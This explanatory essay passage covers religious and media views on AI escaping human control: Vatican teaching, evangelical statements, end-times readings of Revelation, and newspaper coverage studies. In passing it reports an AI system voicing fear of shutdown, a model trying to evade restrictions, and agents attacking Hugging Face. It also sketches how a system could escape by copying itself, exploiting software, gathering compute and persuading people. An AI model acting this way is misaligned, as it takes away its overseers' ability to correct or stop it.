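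Feeling safe around a robot because it doesn't look human could be a more serious mistake. The Radboud researchers advise designers to keep everyday robots recognisably robotic, like the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. The New Atlantis similarly recommends robots like R2-D2, the squat droid in *Star Wars*, over lifelike androids. This advice is sensible for avoiding unease, and it would also help with the problem Wales describes. But the same software could run in either body, and a friendlier shape would not make it easier to correct or switch off.

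A body can still affect control in less direct ways. It lets a machine act in the physical world, although wheels and a gripper would often do as well as legs and hands. A human face may also make people trust a machine or hesitate to turn it off, which is how Ava gets out of Nathan's house in *Ex Machina*. The danger there comes from liking the robot too much, which can happen even without a face. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, was a person, partly because it talked about God and said it was afraid of being turned off. He hired a lawyer to represent it, and Google eventually fired him.

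## What do religious bodies teach about AI escaping control?

Blake Lemoine, an engineer and ordained Christian priest, said he judged LaMDA to be a person based on his religious beliefs. The Catholic Church and the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention have used theirs to reach the opposite conclusion. Both hold that no machine can bear moral responsibility, a view that is hard to reconcile with a robot deciding to rebel. They worry more that people may use AI to dominate others or let it make decisions they ought to make themselves. But some Catholics and evangelicals also fear that engineers will build systems nobody can control, a fear that doesn't depend on the machines having a will.

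### Goals that people assign

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. They wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, priests and bishops, but hoped that people outside the Church would read it too.

Much of the note is about the word "intelligence". Computer scientists usually define intelligence by results, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human being's. The Vatican finds this too narrow and follows Thomas Aquinas, who held that human intelligence involves both grasping a truth directly and reasoning towards one step by step. People do both with a body, among other people, over a lifetime, while an AI system learns only from records of such lives. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that it is a product of human intelligence,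 not an artificial form of it.

In paragraph 39, the Vatican teaches that only human beings are moral agents, who decide freely, accept the consequences and can follow a conscience. In paragraph 45, it says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them, but sometimes in ways that humans cannot reconstruct. It also warns that as AI models become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish".

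So the Vatican does expect that people could lose some control, and expects it of machines without self-determination.

However, the claim about assigned goals is too simple for systems that learn. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program they had trained to reach a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program often went to the end instead. It had learned a different goal from the one they assigned, and nobody could have told the difference while the coin stayed at the end. Neither the program, in Totschnig's sense, nor its makers had chosen that goal. If more capable systems also learn goals that nobody chose, the Vatican has understated its case.

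The note discusses superintelligence only briefly. It reports that some researchers hope for it while others fear it could "eclipse the human person", and it calls these possibilities hypothetical without taking a side. It takes a firmer position on autonomous weapons, repeating some AI researchers' warning that they could lead to machines that threaten humanity's survival and asking readers to take the danger seriously. Francis had told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

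### Responsible for what nobody understands

The Vatican gives far more space to what AI researchers call passive loss of control. It warns that a few companies hold most of the power over AI, and that no single person can oversee the vast datasets the systems use. It says workers may lose skills and have to keep pace with machines, and students who rely on AI may become unable to do some things without it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, the Vatican warns that human labour may lose its economic value, but it insists that people's lives are valuable whatever they produce.

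Its main remedy is human responsibility. Someone must be accountable at each stage of a decision that involves AI, and the people who use a system share responsibility with those who built it, because they have delegated power to it. It also holds that doctors must never leave treatment decisions to a machine.

These rules are reasonable, and they would discourage the gadget worshippers Wiener described, who wanted a device to take the blame. But naming a responsible person does not give that person control. The Vatican admits that very deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached its answer, and that the results may become clear only in the medium or long term. An official who approves such a system may be answerable for something she can neither explain nor correct, and she may have retired before the harm appears. Responsibility works best as a reason not to deploy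 such a system, and the note would be stronger if it drew that conclusion more often.

In the note, the Vatican also discourages people from treating AI as a person. It describes AI as "a tool, not a person" and considers it always wrong to present it as one. It fears that children who get used to chatbots might start treating people the same way, as a means of getting whatever they want. Jordan Wales has a similar fear about androids and their owners, but the Vatican's concern applies even to AI without a humanlike body.

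On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the passage in which the Vatican connects this mistake with idolatry. Biblical idols have mouths but cannot speak, whereas AI at least seems to speak, which could make it more seductive. People who turn to AI as something greater than themselves risk creating "a substitute for God". But because people made AI and trained it on their own writings, the Vatican argues that they would be worshipping themselves and would become "enslaved to [their] own work". This could happen even if AI remained entirely obedient, because people could stop wanting to give it orders.

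### What Leo XIV means by "disarming" AI

Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of document a pope issues, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which responded to the poverty of factory workers in the industrial revolution. The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) contains the speech he gave to introduce it ten days later. Leo XIV thinks AI may have even greater consequences than industrialisation did.

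The most alarming line in the speech concerns autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". Leo says "very troubling voices" have told him this, but he doesn't identify the voices or the weapons. The line isn't formal teaching. It is good evidence that such weapons worry the pope, but rather poor evidence of what any existing weapon can do.

Leo then states what he calls the encyclical's disturbing conviction, that AI "needs to be disarmed". He admits the word is strong and says he chose it to get attention. He means that people should free AI from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compares this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, which rests on the view that any great technical power needs moral judgement and public control. He says AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone,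 and he doesn't want to abolish it.

Leo's examples are mostly about the people who use AI as an instrument. He has heard of algorithms that deny people healthcare, jobs or security on the basis of prejudiced data. He mentions people who have no voice when others make decisions about them. Nothing in the speech suggests that a machine might want something. Even the ungovernable weapons could be dangerous simply because they act too fast, or in too many places, for an officer to intervene.

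The nuclear comparison suits this view well because a warhead has no plans of its own, and governments have limited the danger through agreements with other governments that own them. It suits AI agents less well. Inspectors can count missiles, but anyone who obtains a copy of a program can make another in minutes. A stored warhead also doesn't try to escape. If AI systems did resist correction, an agreement among their owners could still keep people from building them, but it would be too late once they were built.

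Leo has also warned of "a new Tower of Babel". He contrasts destructive ambition with the work of Nehemiah, who, as he recalls in the encyclical, gathered the discouraged people of Jerusalem to rebuild its ruined walls. In the biblical account, families and guilds each repair a stretch of wall, often the one in front of their own houses. The comparison is helpful because the two projects hardly differ in technology, but do differ in who takes part and whom the work is for. Leo adds that he learned something similar as a missionary in Peru, where rebuilding after the 2017 floods in the north meant restoring trust as well as houses.

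He thinks AI can neither take over what is most important about people nor make it obsolete, because each person has a freedom, an inner life and a calling to love and worship that no machine can "replace or block". This answers those who hope, or fear, that machines will supersede humanity as Hans Moravec imagined. It is weaker as a claim about control, because people governed by machines they couldn't switch off would presumably keep their inner freedom, as a prisoner does.

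Catholic teaching also gives a reason to care about future generations. In *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, Francis wrote that solidarity between generations is a matter of basic justice, because the world also belongs to those who will come later. He was thinking of pollution and exhausted resources, but the principle covers any damage that later generations cannot repair, so it would also apply to Forster's Machine.

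### An adviser who would stop the race

Paolo Benanti takes a stricter line in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an article for Transformer, a publication about AI. Benanti is a Franciscan friar and professor of moral philosophy who advises the Vatican on AI. Despite its title, the article is a signed opinion piece and doesn't commit the Church to anything.

He considers it equally "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems and to delegate too many critical decisions to them. He would allow superintelligence only if scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and controllably, and if the public clearly consented. He also signed the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban until the same two conditions are met.

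Benanti's first condition would stop the work for now, since experts disagree even about whether AI could ever escape control. It is still milder than the one Michael Bess set for his self-improving android, which was complete certainty. But researchers learn how to control AI partly by building it. If they may test moderately capable systems, somebody must decide how capable a system can be before it needs permission. Benanti calls for binding international treaties and independent oversight, which could settle this, but he doesn't say what the limit should be.

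The consent condition has a gap that matters for the popular fear, because the people who would live longest with the result are not yet alive to consent. A permanent change needs a better justification than majority support in one generation. Benanti doesn't discuss this, but his proposed right to live free of AI might help a little. If enough people used it, later generations would at least have neighbours who, unlike almost everyone in Forster's story, still knew how to manage without the machines.

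Benanti also insists that an AI system must always remain a legal object. He argues that it could have no rights, because rights belong to beings capable of duties and moral reflection, and that the companies and governments that create it would have to answer for whatever it did. This seems a sensible way to stop companies from blaming their software, but it is less convincing as a theory of rights, because babies have rights and no duties. One reader protested in the comments that Benanti was condemning a new kind of being to eternal slavery before anyone had investigated what it was.

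### Southern Baptists and other evangelicals

Protestants have no central authority like the Vatican. The best-known evangelical text on AI is a 2019 statement of principles from the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, which handles public policy for the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Dozens of evangelical leaders backed the statement.

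The signatories expect AI to far surpass many human abilities. They deny that people can hand over their moral responsibility to any AI, present or future, and believe that God will judge people for what their tools do. They also deny that anyone should use technology to take over the dominion that God has given to humanity alone. This last denial, a rule about how people use technology, is the closest they come to the fear of losing control.

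They then say they do not fear the future, because nothing people make can defeat God's plan or replace human beings as the bearers of his image. Southern Baptist delegates took a similar attitude in a 2023 resolution on AI and other new technologies. They opposed both uncritical enthusiasm and fearful rejection, and urged churches to help shape the technology early.

Christians can believe that AI cannot defeat God's plan and still expect it to do terrible harm, because they believe the plan has survived plagues, massacres and two world wars. The 2019 statement rules out the final replacement of humanity, but not the collapse of a country's hospitals or the deaths of millions of people. Using it as a reason to ignore safety would be a mistake, and one the signatories avoid by holding people answerable for the tools they make.

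Other evangelicals have addressed control more directly. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Donald Trump. They wanted America to quickly develop AI tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Benanti makes a similar distinction between two things that the general debate over AI often treats as one. The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a company that wants a tool to cure diseases has a commercial reason to let it plan its own experiments, then run them, and eventually do so without asking for approval.

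### The ox that gores

Leaders of several religions have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. The Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah and representatives of Israel's Chief Rabbinate joined in January 2023. Buddhists and leaders of several other religions followed in July 2024, at a meeting in Hiroshima.

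The signatories endorse six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security together with privacy. These principles are about ordinary products, such as a program that sorts job applications. None of them deals with a machine that people can't switch off, though a system that escaped control would certainly violate some of them. The signatures show that these leaders want humane and accountable AI, but they are poor evidence that the world's religions share a fear of losing control to it.

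Jewish law is more useful on this subject than any recent declaration because it has long dealt with dangerous things that act on their own. According to Exodus 21, if an ox with no history of goring kills someone, the people must stone the ox, but its owner is not liable. If the owner had been warned that the ox gored and failed to guard it, he must die unless he is allowed to pay a ransom. Under the Talmud's rules for property damage, the owner of an ox with no record of goring pays for half the damage, and the owner of a habitual gorer pays for all of it.

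Under the law, the owner's liability for the ox depends on what he knew and what he did about it, not on whether the ox was wicked. The Talmud also forbids people to keep a vicious dog or a rickety ladder at home, a rule that Rabbi Natan derived from the biblical command to put a railing around a roof. His rule covers both, though only the dog moves by itself.

These rules fit AI fairly well. A company whose model has already tried to get round its restrictions is like the owner of an ox that has gored before. The comparison fails when the danger is very large, because compensation requires survivors to pay and receive it. For a system that might cause irreversible harm, the rule about the dog is more useful than the rule about damages, since it applies before any harm is done. Modern rabbis have begun to address these questions. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved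 an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on autonomous machines, which deals with liability for the harm they cause and how far people may let them make moral decisions.

Muslims can find a basis for human responsibility in Qur'an 33:72, where God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it out of fear, and human beings accept it. Commentators commonly take the trust to be moral responsibility. On that interpretation, people cannot pass it on to a machine, however intelligent. The verse ends by calling humanity unjust and ignorant, which gives little assurance that people will manage their creations well.

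The Buddha taught that even people have no permanent self or soul, so a Buddhist can't use the soul to distinguish people from machines, as Christians usually do. In conversations with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a stream of consciousness could one day enter a computer, if the machine became a suitable physical basis for it. He joked that a scientist who spent his whole life with computers might be reborn in one. This leaves open whether such a computer would be dangerous. In Buddhist terms, that would presumably depend on whether it had the craving and hatred that lead people to do harm, though a machine could also do harm without either.

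### Does a machine need a soul to rebel?

Many believers are reassured by the argument that machines cannot rebel, because rebellion is a free choice, free choice belongs to the soul, and no engineer can put a soul into a machine.

In its note on AI, the Vatican teaches that free will belongs to the soul and that a machine is not a moral agent. It does not conclude that machines are therefore safe, and six paragraphs after denying them moral agency, it warns that control over them may diminish.

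Alan Turing discussed a related argument in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that machines can't think because thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this seemed to limit God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, and could do the same for a machine. He added that the machine's builders would no more be usurping God's power than parents do when they have children. Turing admitted that he wasn't much impressed by theological arguments, and a believer can easily reply that God may be able to give a machine a soul without ever choosing to.

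Even if machines have no souls, they could still escape human control. A machine without a soul cannot rebel if rebellion means a morally responsible decision to overthrow a rightful authority, but neither can a flood or a virus, and people have often failed to stop those. A program that copies itself to another computer whenever someone tries to delete it would be just as hard to delete if it had no inner life. On the view of both the Vatican and the Southern Baptists, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no souls, but they attacked it anyway.

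Some people instead use the argument to show that machines will never be able to escape. If understanding and creativity come from the soul, they reason, a machine without one should eventually reach a limit, and a clever person should be able to outwit it. Another reader of Benanti's article pointed out that even if people have souls and AI systems don't, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so nobody can use their absence to set a limit on what AI will be able to do.

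The Vatican's own distinctions support that reader. It denies that AI can think, love or follow a conscience, but accepts that AI performs tasks very well, in some fields already better than people. To escape human control, a system would mostly have to perform tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software, making plans, obtaining money or computing power, and writing convincing messages to people who might help it. People could believe those messages whether or not the system understood them. The Vatican also says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which is cautious wording if discernment depends on a soul.

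The lack of a soul could even make matters worse. A human tyrant may listen to his conscience or to a priest, and some have given up power as a result. If the Vatican is right that only people can hear the voice of conscience, nobody could appeal to a machine's conscience. Engineers might train a machine to behave as if it had one, perhaps quite reliably, but if the training failed, there would be no real conscience to appeal to.

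## Why do some believers see AI in end-times prophecy?

Many preachers begin with Revelation 13:15, where the image of a beast speaks. The Vatican added a short reference to the same verse when it wrote that AI at least seems to speak. *AI Has a God Problem*, a Wall Street Journal report (Higgins, 2026), describes a recent sermon on Revelation by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. "AI wants to be God," he warned a congregation of about 150, whose questions had prompted the sermon. Hutchinson has preached for roughly fifty years, and he says he hears more anxiety about AI than about anything else, including wars and the economy.

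Hutchinson's sentence gives AI an ambition of its own, as the popular fear does. The image of the beast has no such ambition.

### Eight verses

In Revelation 13, a seven-headed beast rises from the sea. Christians who read the book as a forecast usually take this beast for the Antichrist, the enemy of God who will rule until Jesus defeats him. In verses 11 to 18, a second beast, known as the false prophet, rises from the earth and works for the first. It makes fire fall from heaven and tells people to make an image of the first beast. It gives the image breath, and the image speaks and causes the death of anyone who won't worship it. Everyone must take a mark on the right hand or forehead, and nobody without it may buy or sell. The passage ends with the number of the beast, 666.

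The image's speech is the easiest detail to match with AI. In *Prophecy Update 597*, the Californian pastor Gene Pensiero remarks that the talking image seemed outrageous a few years ago and now "sounds like Artificial Intelligence." In *The Image that Speaks*, Ferguson (2025), also a pastor, points to software that makes lifelike pictures and mimics voices. Ferguson had often wondered about the image earlier, when scientists cloned sheep and engineers developed robots.

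The breath given to the image in Revelation is harder to match to AI. The sermon *The Rise of AI and the Future of the Church* (Hamrick, 2025) argues from the Greek word *pneuma*, which can mean spirit, that a demonic spirit will live in the image, speak through it and kill those who refuse to worship. But *pneuma* is also an ordinary word for breath or wind, so the word alone doesn't show that a demon is involved. Another sermon on the chapter, *Technology and the Christian 6* (Jueckstock, 2026), treats AI as the speaking image but calls it a man-made idol that lacks the breath of life. If so, today's AI lacks the breath that the image in Revelation has.

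*Lennox On AI and the End of All Things* (Muehlenberg, 2025) quotes the Oxford mathematician John Lennox, who attributes the worship to godlike qualities such as immortality, omniscience and an oracle's ability to answer almost any question. These qualities might well tempt people to worship a machine. In Revelation, however, the false prophet deceives people with signs such as fire from heaven, and those who still refuse to worship are threatened with death. Nothing in Revelation's account suggests that the image knows everything or answers questions.

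Hamrick thinks the technology for the mark of the beast already exists, and cites 4,000 Swedes who have a chip the size of a grain of rice in their hands that lets them into their workplace and bank account. *Is A.I. the Coming Anti-Christ??*, a column in the local newspaper Era-Enterprise, predicts that the Antichrist will use AI to gain control of the world's finances. But the Swedes chose their chips and can shop without them. The mark is sinister because nobody can refuse it, and a government could make a system just as compulsory with paper ration cards.

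Interpreters also disagree about which prophetic figure AI is, which suggests that the prophecies fit it only loosely. Correio Braziliense's *Por que algumas pessoas acreditam que a IA é um Anticristo* (2026) mentions some who think it is the false prophet and others who think it is the Antichrist. McClain (2026), in *AI*, a lesson at a Baptist church, connects it with the fourth beast in the Book of Daniel. Harrison House's *Will AI Usher In the Beast System?* describes it as a throne for the beast and his speaking image, and denies that it is real intelligence.

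### An image that obeys

The image of the beast never rebels. People make it on the false prophet's orders, and it then enforces the worship he wants. In Hamrick's reading, the will inside the image belongs to a demon.

Earlier in the same sermon, Hamrick says superintelligence could overpower people for its own purposes of control and worship. This is much closer to the popular fear, but he adds that we have seen it only in fiction. Fiction also seems to guide how some writers read the passage. American Faith & Freedom's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence in the Church* asks readers to think about HAL from *2001*, then looks for something similar in the Bible and finds the image of the beast.

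*The AI Future They Warned Us About Has Arrived* (2026), a prophecy podcast from Now The End Begins, comes closest to warning about a loss of control. It mocks the promise that people would control AI and never let it cross the line. But it says the danger lies in the "lost and God-hating world" that uses AI.

The prophecy hardly concerns later generations. The first beast rules for forty-two months (Revelation 13:5), and in chapter 19 it ends up in a lake of fire with the false prophet. Many of these preachers also expect Jesus to take believers off the earth beforehand, in what they call the rapture, and Hamrick assures his listeners that Christians won't be here to receive the mark. His advice is therefore personal: less screen time, more Bible reading and more patience in waiting for God's answers.

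### One person at the head of the web

Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, has linked computers to the Antichrist because of the power they could give one person, not because he supposes they have desires of their own. Clark and Bell (2019), in *Smartphone users warned to be careful of the Antichrist*, report a television interview in which he called the Antichrist "the person who will be at the head of the worldwide web". He reasoned that phones reveal where their owners are, what interests them and what frightens them. Anyone who could gather and use all this information would have enormous power, and for Kirill "such control from one place" foreshadows the Antichrist.

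Some Russians suspected a political motive, because Kirill is close to President Vladimir Putin, whose government was restricting the internet. Critics accused Kirill of giving the government's policy divine authority. His argument ought to apply to governments too, because a state that monitors everybody's messages exercises control from one place.

Robots seem to have bothered Kirill less. At an Orthodox student forum before that interview, he did not take the hand that a robot called Fedor held out to him, according to The Moscow Times. He doubted that a robot could "mentor a person into maturity", but was content to let robots "do their thing" if teachers brought up the children.

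By September 2024 Kirill sounded more worried about AI itself. www1.ru's *Патриарх Кирилл предрек апокалипсис* reports a speech in St Petersburg in which he warned that AI could become as dangerous as an atomic bomb unless people also developed morally and spiritually. He said the main task was to keep it under human control. He was warning about losing control of AI, but not about a machine with a will, since he compared it to a bomb and his remedy was to improve people.

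His two warnings are hard to heed together. Keeping AI under human control is a good safeguard against a machine that might escape, but not against a tyrant who owns the machine, because an AI that obeyed him more reliably would make his rule more secure.

### The one-eyed deceiver

Islam has a similar figure, the Dajjal. In the hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, he is a man blind in one eye who claims to be God and performs wonders until Jesus returns and kills him. *Yapay zeka 'kıyamet' senaryolarına dahil edildi*, a report on the American preachers in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, translates "Antichrist" as "Deccal", the Turkish form of Dajjal. Turkish Muslims thus read the Christian preachers' claim in their own religious vocabulary.

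Muslims were connecting the Dajjal with technology long before chatbots. In *The Road to Mecca* (1954), Muhammad Asad, an Austrian-born convert, recalled traditions that the Dajjal can see and hear things at the far ends of the earth. He thought this described modern technical civilisation well, which he saw as one-eyed because it looks only at material progress. Preachers could easily extend the comparison to AI. But Asad was criticising people who put their faith in machines, and he didn't describe machines escaping their makers' control. A Muslim who takes the hadith literally would have to look, as Kirill does, for a man who uses AI.

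### Barcodes and a computer called the Beast

Prophecy writers have found the mark of the beast in computers before. In *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992), a study of prophecy belief in modern America, the historian Paul Boyer traced this habit of fitting new inventions to biblical verses. In the 1970s a rumour spread that a giant computer in Brussels, nicknamed "the Beast", would give everyone on earth a number. The story seems to have come from a Christian novel.

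Mary Stewart Relfe then warned in *When Your Money Fails* (1981) that barcodes concealed the number 666. The standard American barcode does have a pair of thin lines at the beginning, middle and end, and each pair resembles the pattern for a 6. But these lines only mark where the two halves of the code start and stop, and don't stand for any digit. George Laurer, the IBM engineer who designed the code, called the resemblance a coincidence, like the six letters in each of his three names. Nearly everything in shops now has a barcode, but customers don't need one on their hands to buy things.

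Believers have identified even more people than machines as the Antichrist. Denison Forum's *Is AI a tool for the Antichrist?* mentions a series of Roman emperors and the pope, who was Martin Luther's candidate. Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, adds Napoleon, whom Britain's ruling elite chose. Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University in North Carolina, told Correio Braziliense that his grandmother had suspected Franklin Roosevelt. During the Cold War the candidate was the Soviet Union, and after the attacks of 2001 some Christians chose Islam.

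These failures show that a striking fit is poor evidence, because people in each period thought they had one. The next identification could still be right, since believers expect only one final Antichrist. Astral Codex Ten's *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025) jokingly makes the same point about striking fits by using Revelation to forecast the future of AI. Such jokes can be hard to tell from sincere prophecy. In *Demonic Artificial Intelligence (AI) fulfilling 666?*, a broadcast by a small church, Thiel and Dupuie list the AI product Perplexity and then ask whether Jesus warned of "perplexity". He does in the King James translation of Luke 21:25, where the word refers to the bewilderment of nations.

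Readers in the Roman Empire would have found the passage easier to understand. Hebrew letters also serve as numbers, and those in "Neron Caesar", the emperor Nero, add up to 666 (50 + 200 + 6 + 50 + 100 + 60 + 200). Some early manuscripts of Revelation give the number as 616, which is the total without the final *n* of "Neron". Interpretations based on barcodes or AI can't explain this variant. Talking images were familiar too. The satirist Lucian, writing in the second century, described a prophet who made his snake god seem to speak by having an assistant talk through a tube made of cranes' windpipes.

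A believer can reply that a prophecy may come true twice, once in Rome and again in the end times. McClain calls this "double application". It keeps the modern reading possible but makes it almost impossible to test, because no evidence about Rome could count against it.

Some believers criticise linking AI to end-times prophecy. Manhood Rediscovered's *AI THE MODERN TOWER OF BABEL* (2026), a Christian blog post, condemns prophecy centred on the Antichrist as heretical and very lucrative, and insists that AI will never be like *I, Robot*. Stephen Driscoll, an Australian pastor, told Correio Braziliense that AI is a "plausible candidate" for the Antichrist but that Christians have better uses for the Bible. *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*, a post on an online forum, proposes a website to win Christians over to AI safety. A commenter objected to the site's use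 of Revelation, saying that many evangelicals have "antibodies" against such arguments.

The theologian Noreen Herzfeld says in the same Correio Braziliense report that these readings still persist because talk of the end times flourishes when life is changing quickly. It makes the upheaval seem part of God's plan instead of random, she says, and people who believe that God is still in control can ask what they ought to do. The readings also have a large audience. In a 2022 Pew survey, about 40 per cent of American adults, and 47 per cent of Christians, said that we are living in the end times. Hutchinson has noticed that secular warnings help him, because the more predictions of doom people hear, the more they conclude that "the preacher must have been right".

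### An Antichrist who promises safety

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, reverses the usual warning in his lectures, where the Antichrist wins power by offering to protect people from dangerous technology. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026) traces the argument to 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul warns of sudden destruction while people are saying "peace and safety". Thiel reads that phrase as the Antichrist's slogan.

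International Business Times' *Peter Thiel Warns of Coming Antichrist in Rome Lectures* (2026) describes the rest of the scenario. People fear AI, climate change and war, and a leader promises to save them, then imposes a world government. Thiel calls this figure a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". In an interview that The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican* reproduces in part, the journalist Ross Douthat suggested that such an Antichrist would offer an escape from Skynet and the Terminator. Thiel agreed, so in his account the Antichrist uses the fear of rogue machines to win people over.

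Part of this is reasonable. A worldwide ban on some kind of AI would need inspectors with real power, and rulers have often used emergencies to take more power than they needed. But governments have inspected one another's nuclear sites for decades without forming a world state. Thiel also treats people who want very different things as one movement. According to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, his "legionnaires of the antichrist" include the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns against building superintelligence.

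Thiel hopes that America will hold back the Antichrist, as the *katechon*, or restrainer, of Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. He admits that anything strong enough to do this is also strong enough to become the Antichrist. Douthat raised a similar point, asking whether the Antichrist wouldn't use the surveillance and military technology that Thiel invests in. Thiel gave the weak reply that he obviously didn't think he was bringing this about.

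Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why an Antichrist would give up technology when new inventions could make him look more godlike. Thiel answers that further progress might threaten a ruler already in power. But such a ruler would presumably ban only other people's research and continue his own.

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth draws on the same tradition, but he would stop the technological progress that Thiel would speed up. In *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, Bernstein reports Kingsnorth's prediction that constant progress will produce beings that are "very Antichrist-like". Since the two men disagree, a Christian will have to decide on other grounds whether people should build more powerful AI.

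### Engineers with a heaven of their own

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that technologists have an apocalypse too. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise the belief that he calls "Apocalyptic AI":

1. The world divides into mind and body, or software and hardware.
2. People suffer because biological minds learn slowly and die.
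3. A glorious new world of computation will overcome this.
4. People will live in that world alongside AI systems by uploading their minds into machines.

Geraci found these ideas chiefly in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he thinks their structure comes from Jewish and Christian writings, including Revelation. In Apocalyptic AI, technology creates a paradise on earth before machines displace biological life, much as Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years in Revelation before God replaces the old world.

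Some technologists now use religious language openly. Creative Good (2026), a newsletter, quotes an AI executive who told the New York Times that people in San Francisco say matter-of-factly that they want to "build a machine God". This supports Geraci's account of where the hopes come from. It doesn't settle whether those hopes are realistic, because a forecast about computers could be right even if its plot came from the Bible.

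The thesis also covers hope better than fear. Moravec and Kurzweil welcome the machines that preachers dread. In an essay for the same symposium, Beth Singler argues that anxiety lies behind both attitudes.

### Worship without revolt

The New Testament scholar James McGrath writes in *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), on his blog religionprof, that he worries less about a conscious machine turning on its makers than about people who "treat the work of their hands as divine." National Catholic Reporter similarly suggests that the greatest present threat may be people who treat AI as godlike, rather than AI that has become so.

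McGrath's concern fits Revelation 13 better than a robot uprising does, since the whole passage is about false worship. That concern could also come true with much less advanced technology. Mawyer, in *Over the Past Several Years, Here’s What We’ve Learned About AI*, says a machine "does not need a soul to deceive", only a convincing imitation of intelligence.

Few people literally worship AI. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI, and closed it in 2021. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he announced its revival in 2023 and claimed a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Far more people privately ask a chatbot for guidance, as others might ask a priest or an oracle.

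McGrath's concern is compatible with the fear of losing control, because people who revered a machine would be slow to correct it and even slower to switch it off. They might also be obeying its owners without noticing. The anthropologist Webb Keane, whom Bernstein interviewed, warns that crediting AI with divine powers strengthens the corporations that sell it.

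## How do the press and commentators use the rogue-machine story, and does it mislead?

Many of the secular predictions of doom that help preachers like Joseph Hutchinson come from newspapers and broadcasters, which often explain AI through a well-known film or novel. This shortens the explanation, but the familiar plot can also make it harder to see what is new about a real event.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

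*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examines how the New York Times's coverage of AI changed between January 1986 and May 2016. From more than three million articles, Fast and Horvitz picked out more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale, and mark which of 15 hopes and fears it expressed.

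Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control more than tripled after the 1980s. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also grew.

The tripling started from a very low level, since the readers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. A paragraph counted if even one reader marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that fear. They also gave the readers Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples of loss of control. A reader with those examples in mind might mark a film review but miss an article about officials who can no longer work without their software.

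Fiction probably doesn't explain most of the growth in the fear of losing control. The newspaper linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, long before that fear became common. One of its later articles, from 2009, reports that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, in discussions that Horvitz himself had helped to organise. So at least some of the new alarm came from reporters describing what scientists had told them.

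The study stops six years before the launch of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, examines 5,846 English-language news articles from the six months on either side of that launch. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and the articles connected AI more closely with danger and relied more on experts and political leaders. Coverage may therefore no longer be more optimistic than pessimistic, as it was in the earlier decades.

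### What Frankenstein is for

In 2026 commentators used *Frankenstein* mainly to criticise the makers of AI. Patricca (2026) writes "We are Victor now" in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, a column for the Windy City Times in Chicago. He thinks Victor's great failure was abandoning the creature rather than creating it. Budde makes the same point about technology companies in *Frankenstein and AI*. Luzzi (2026) argues in *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, an essay for Time, that the novel can help people understand AI and deal with it.

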